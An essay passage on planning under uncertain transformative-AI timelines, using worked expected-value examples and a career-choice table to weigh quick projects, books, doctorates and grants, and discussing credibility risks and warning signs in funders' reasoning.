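Suppose a quick project is worth 10 units if transformative AI arrives within five years and 3 if it arrives later. A book is worth nothing in the first case and 8 units in the second. At Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the quick project has an expected value of 4.4 and the book 6.4. At a 50% chance, the quick project has the higher expected value, 6.5 to 4. If extra leverage doubles the quick project's value when AI comes early, the two have equal expected value even at Ord's 20%.

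The weakest of the commenter's reasons is that greater danger means greater leverage. Suppose some work multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.1. The chance of a good outcome rises by 2.4 percentage points if it was 50%, but by less than half a point if it was 5% or 95%. Work does the most good when the chance is near 50%, so it has less leverage under short timelines if they leave almost no hope. Another commenter similarly argued that alignment research looks less promising if there is too little time to finish it, and preferred trying to gain more time.

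Neglect is a better reason to act early, and Ord partly accepts it. He thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But funders are already responding, and if funding for AI safety keeps growing as fast as Coefficient Giving's has, the advantage of acting early will shrink. The commenter was most sympathetic to the objection that work on making the future good, as well as safe, may have more leverage if AI comes later.

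### Choosing a career

A donor can divide money between plans for AI arriving early and plans for it arriving late, but a person can't spend the next five years both finishing a doctorate and working full time in government. Some choices are also hard to reverse. Someone who gives up a place at medical school or turns down a permanent post may not get it back if AI takes longer than expected.

Suppose a graduate can start work now and do 1 unit of good a year, or take a five-year doctorate and then do 2 units a year. Transformative AI will arrive in either 4 years or 15, and only work done before it arrives counts.

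| | AI in 4 years | AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start work now | 4 | 15 |
| Doctorate first | 0 | 20 |
| Doctorate, with half a unit of useful work each year | 2 | 22.5 |

Starting now is better than the plain doctorate if the chance of the early date is above 56%. If the graduate also does useful work during the doctorate, the threshold rises to 79%. The leverage argument can reverse the choice by lowering both thresholds. If work is three times as valuable when AI comes early, they fall to 29% and 56%. A graduate could reasonably choose either path, and a short median date alone doesn't rule out the doctorate.

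A campaigner for a pause in AI development has seen people make that mistake. Some told her a doctorate was obviously out of the question, as if they could do nothing useful until they graduated, though she had organised fellow students while at university. Others dropped projects that would peak in 2029, spent months looking for something quicker, and found work that was probably worth less even over the same period. Another participant in the discussion thought building skills, organisations or movements could sometimes give people ten times as much influence, which would easily make up for a moderate chance of being too late.

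A group can prepare for both early and late AGI even though each member can't. If most people who work on AI risk are preparing for an early date, one more person may do more good by preparing for a late one, especially if they are suited to it. Judging this requires some knowledge of what everyone else is doing, and Ord admits that the full range of work is hard to know. Preparing for the wrong date also hurts the individual more than the group. Someone with children or debts has good reason to prefer skills that employers will want whenever AGI arrives, and 80,000 Hours itself doesn't think that everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

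### Credibility and the 10% argument

One reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement warned that the organisation could lose credibility for years if AI levels off as an impressive but ordinary technology. Ord similarly worries that many people took the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction, and that they may dismiss everyone who warns about AI if 2027 passes without the events it describes. He observes that forecasters who name a year usually mean their median estimate, while most people take it as a deadline after which they can complain that the forecast was wrong.

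People often reply that the case for working on AI never depended on AGI being likely. In another forum discussion, a participant cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The participant argued that this is easily compatible with a 10% chance, and that 10% is enough to justify what effective altruists spend on AI. Critics answered that the survey doesn't show that most experts would give 10%, and that whether the spending is justified also depends on what else the money could do, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war.

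The grant example shows when the reply works. At a 10% probability, the AI grant's expected value is 145 units, so it wins only if more than 69% of that estimate remains after the discount, which is a high bar for a speculative project. If the loss of credibility from public disappointment would also subtract 100 units when timelines turn out to be long, the expected value falls to 55 and the AI grant loses even without a discount. At a 30% probability, the same loss lowers the expected value from 335 to 265, so the AI grant can still win after a large discount.

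The reply also relied on AI safety having only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. One funder now expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The best projects may still be worth funding at a 10% probability, but the average value of an extra dollar has probably fallen.

Advocates can lose less credibility by stating the odds openly. Someone who says there is a 10% chance of AGI within five years has not made a false prediction if it doesn't arrive. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That statement would not be refuted if 2030 came without transformative AI, though the 2040 forecast could still turn out to be wrong.

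### Signs that the procedure is going wrong

Plans that change with every new model are a bad sign. A new model should change a donor's choice only if it moves the probability across the threshold. If the threshold is 16%, a rise from 30% to 35% should not affect the choice. The campaigner for a pause thought that anyone who keeps changing strategy should have allowed for more powerful models from the start. A plan that no result could change is just as worrying, because its supporters have stopped using the evidence.

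Donors should also distrust a discount they chose after seeing which grant it favours. In the example, a donor who wants to fund AI projects can keep half of the estimate, one who doesn't can keep a quarter, and both will feel they have been careful. Writing down the discount before estimating the grant's value makes this harder, as does using the same discount for AI projects the donor dislikes.

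Support that comes only from friends is another bad sign. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that some grants would attract strong support from friends and little interest elsewhere. Open Philanthropy accepted this risk because a ban on friends' advice might exclude its best ideas, but it required staff to disclose such ties and look for opposing views. It also saw a bad sign if no experienced person outside agreed. Money can create similar pressures. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving now gives away its stakes in AI companies by default, so that its policy grants don't depend on how those companies perform.

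A funder who expects nine in ten grants to fail should be able to name some that did. Otherwise, the funder can excuse every failure by saying that a future success will make up for it. Coefficient Giving lists several disappointments, including research on altering mosquitoes' genes that has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.
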